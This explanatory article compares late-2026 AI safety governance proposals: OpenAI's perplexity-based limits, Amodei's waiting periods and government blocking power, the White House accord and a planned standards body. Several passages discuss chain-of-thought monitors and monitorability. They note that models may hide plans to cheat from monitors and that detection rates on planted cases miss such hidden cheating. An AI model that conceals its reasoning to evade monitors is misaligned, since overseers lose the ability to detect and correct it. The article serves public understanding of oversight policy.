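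On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester records the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower figure means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's published figures. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

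| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants an industry standard to name the first limit and the milestones for exceeding it. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He warns that AI could help improve its own training methods as soon as 2027 and outpace work on monitoring. According to The Straits Times'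 *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he gave no value for the first limit and no date. The range in the last row is an extrapolation, not a proposed limit.

Unlike test scores, perplexity is something developers can measure early in training, before the model has learned to carry out tasks, so a limit on it could take effect before anyone runs a dangerous test. It also changes gradually. The model in the last row has a perplexity 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the model before it, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although equal drops in perplexity don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability.

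The main objection, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that developers' scores are hard to compare because they train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its internal code. Scores can differ even on the same text if developers split it into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models predict the same file, each with a total loss of 7,600. One developer splits the file into 10,000 tokens and reports a loss of 0.76 per token, while the other uses 8,000 larger tokens and reports 0.95. With a limit of 0.80, only the first would have to stop.

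InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because only OpenAI has the code that produces them. A neutral body could deal with both problems by measuring each model's loss per character on a secret test text. Every developer would have to let that body test its unreleased models, and the body would have to replace the text whenever part of it leaked into training data.

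Another weakness, harder to repair, is that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop just short of the limit and keep adding abilities by other means. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements and developing common standards of evaluation and transparency. He describes OpenAI's publication of its figures as a first step, which the company took even though the figures help competitors gauge its progress.

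### Monitorability as the first test

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the essay into company policy on 30 November, Anews reports. In their statement, OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. It also proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

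Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first because it shows a model's progress relative to another model rather than to people. A score of 0.70, for example, does not show whether humans still understand what the model is doing.

This may be why the statement makes monitorability the test for passing the first threshold. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

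If a developer plants 200 known cases of cheating in its records and the monitor finds 190, the developer can report a 95 per cent detection rate for cheating of that sort. The rate for cheating that the model invents and hides could be much lower, and the planted cases cannot reveal it. They are a stand-in, like the trolley's dummy, and the developers would need to agree how to test whether the stand-in is a fair one. The statement sets no pass mark and acknowledges that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

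It also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom notes. In September OpenAI had proposed international technical standards, including shared definitions of good evidence, common measurements of progress towards AI that improves itself, and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend these standards as a licensing system or a requirement for model approval. Each government would decide whether to adopt them in law.

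### A waiting period and a power to block

On the same day, Amodei published a second essay that gave the state a much larger role. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his legislative proposals. Developers would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

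He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic already makes its new frontier models wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

If each model can help to build the next one only after its wait is over, a developer could complete at most 26 generations a year with a wait of 14 days, six with 60 days and four with 90, however fast the work itself became. An inspector can check this rule with a calendar, which makes it much easier to check than perplexity. But waiting 60 days is not evidence that a model is safe, so the rule helps only if people use the time to study the model and someone can extend the wait when they find a problem. The law would also have to define which models count as new frontier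 models, or a developer could describe a new generation as an update.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, so even a modest bill would face resistance, although the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful operation can make the risks very small. This dispute over what level of risk is achievable would remain even if everyone accepted Amodei's list of procedures.

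### The White House accord and the standards body

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the accord's status as of 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will check that models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

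The accord has more participants than any of the perplexity or waiting-period proposals, and it has dates. But each company sets its own standards, so an auditor can confirm that a company meets them without being able to say whether they are as strict as another company's.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Reports up to early December mention no launch.

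The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's news article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the planned body would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, accredit auditors, and decide which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would share the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

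Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and that competitors, especially open-model developers, will have little part in writing its standards. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted that a new institution would solve much, because companies sometimes create one in response to public concern. The founders could reply that they first sought a framework with the government, that this effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told them to reach agreement among themselves.

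### How much the parties have agreed

The table shows the status of each point in early December 2026. "Agreed" means that at least two separate organisations have accepted it, "proposed" means that someone has put it forward or adopted it alone, and "absent" means that the published accounts do not settle it.

| Scheme | Measure | Threshold | Evidence | Reviewer | Reopening rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
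| OpenAI's training guidelines | Proposed: alignment tests and signs that a model recognises tests | Proposed: blocking thresholds, values not reported | Proposed: data reviews, attacks on containment, secure records | Proposed: three senior executives | Proposed: automatic pauses and incident reviews |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Agreed: defined tasks, such as Apollo's four claims | Absent | Agreed: selected models, data, records and staff | Agreed: four organisations | Absent |
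| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposed: perplexity with other evaluations | Absent: no value | Proposed: monitorability first | Absent | Proposed: limits change as safeguards and human abilities improve |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposed: independent safety tests | Proposed: mandatory thresholds, values not reported, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed: risk assessment before training or internal use | Proposed: a government with power to block | Proposed: an agency may extend the wait |
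| White House accord | Agreed in outline: unexpected access to other systems | Absent: each company sets its own standards | Absent | Agreed: external auditor and board committee | Absent |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Proposed: benchmarks for choosing which models to evaluate | Absent | Proposed: outside tests and incident reports | Proposed: accredited auditors | Absent |

Companies have found it easier to agree on who will review their work than on what result would make them stop, partly because a limit puts any company that accepts it alone at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it made its September pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Neither company had any assurance that others would wait.

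Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back better products may look like illegal collusion. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI's wish to keep its standards separate from licensing doesn't remove this difficulty. A government would have to either permit the agreement or impose the limit on everyone by law.

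In November, Canada, France and four other countries joined ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, in a declaration that commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. The companies made some specific promises, such as allowing some independent tests and shutting systems down when things go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the declaration, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. If the signatories agreed on a perplexity limit, Google could lawfully cross it, and every company that had stopped at the limit would then have a reason to reopen the agreement.
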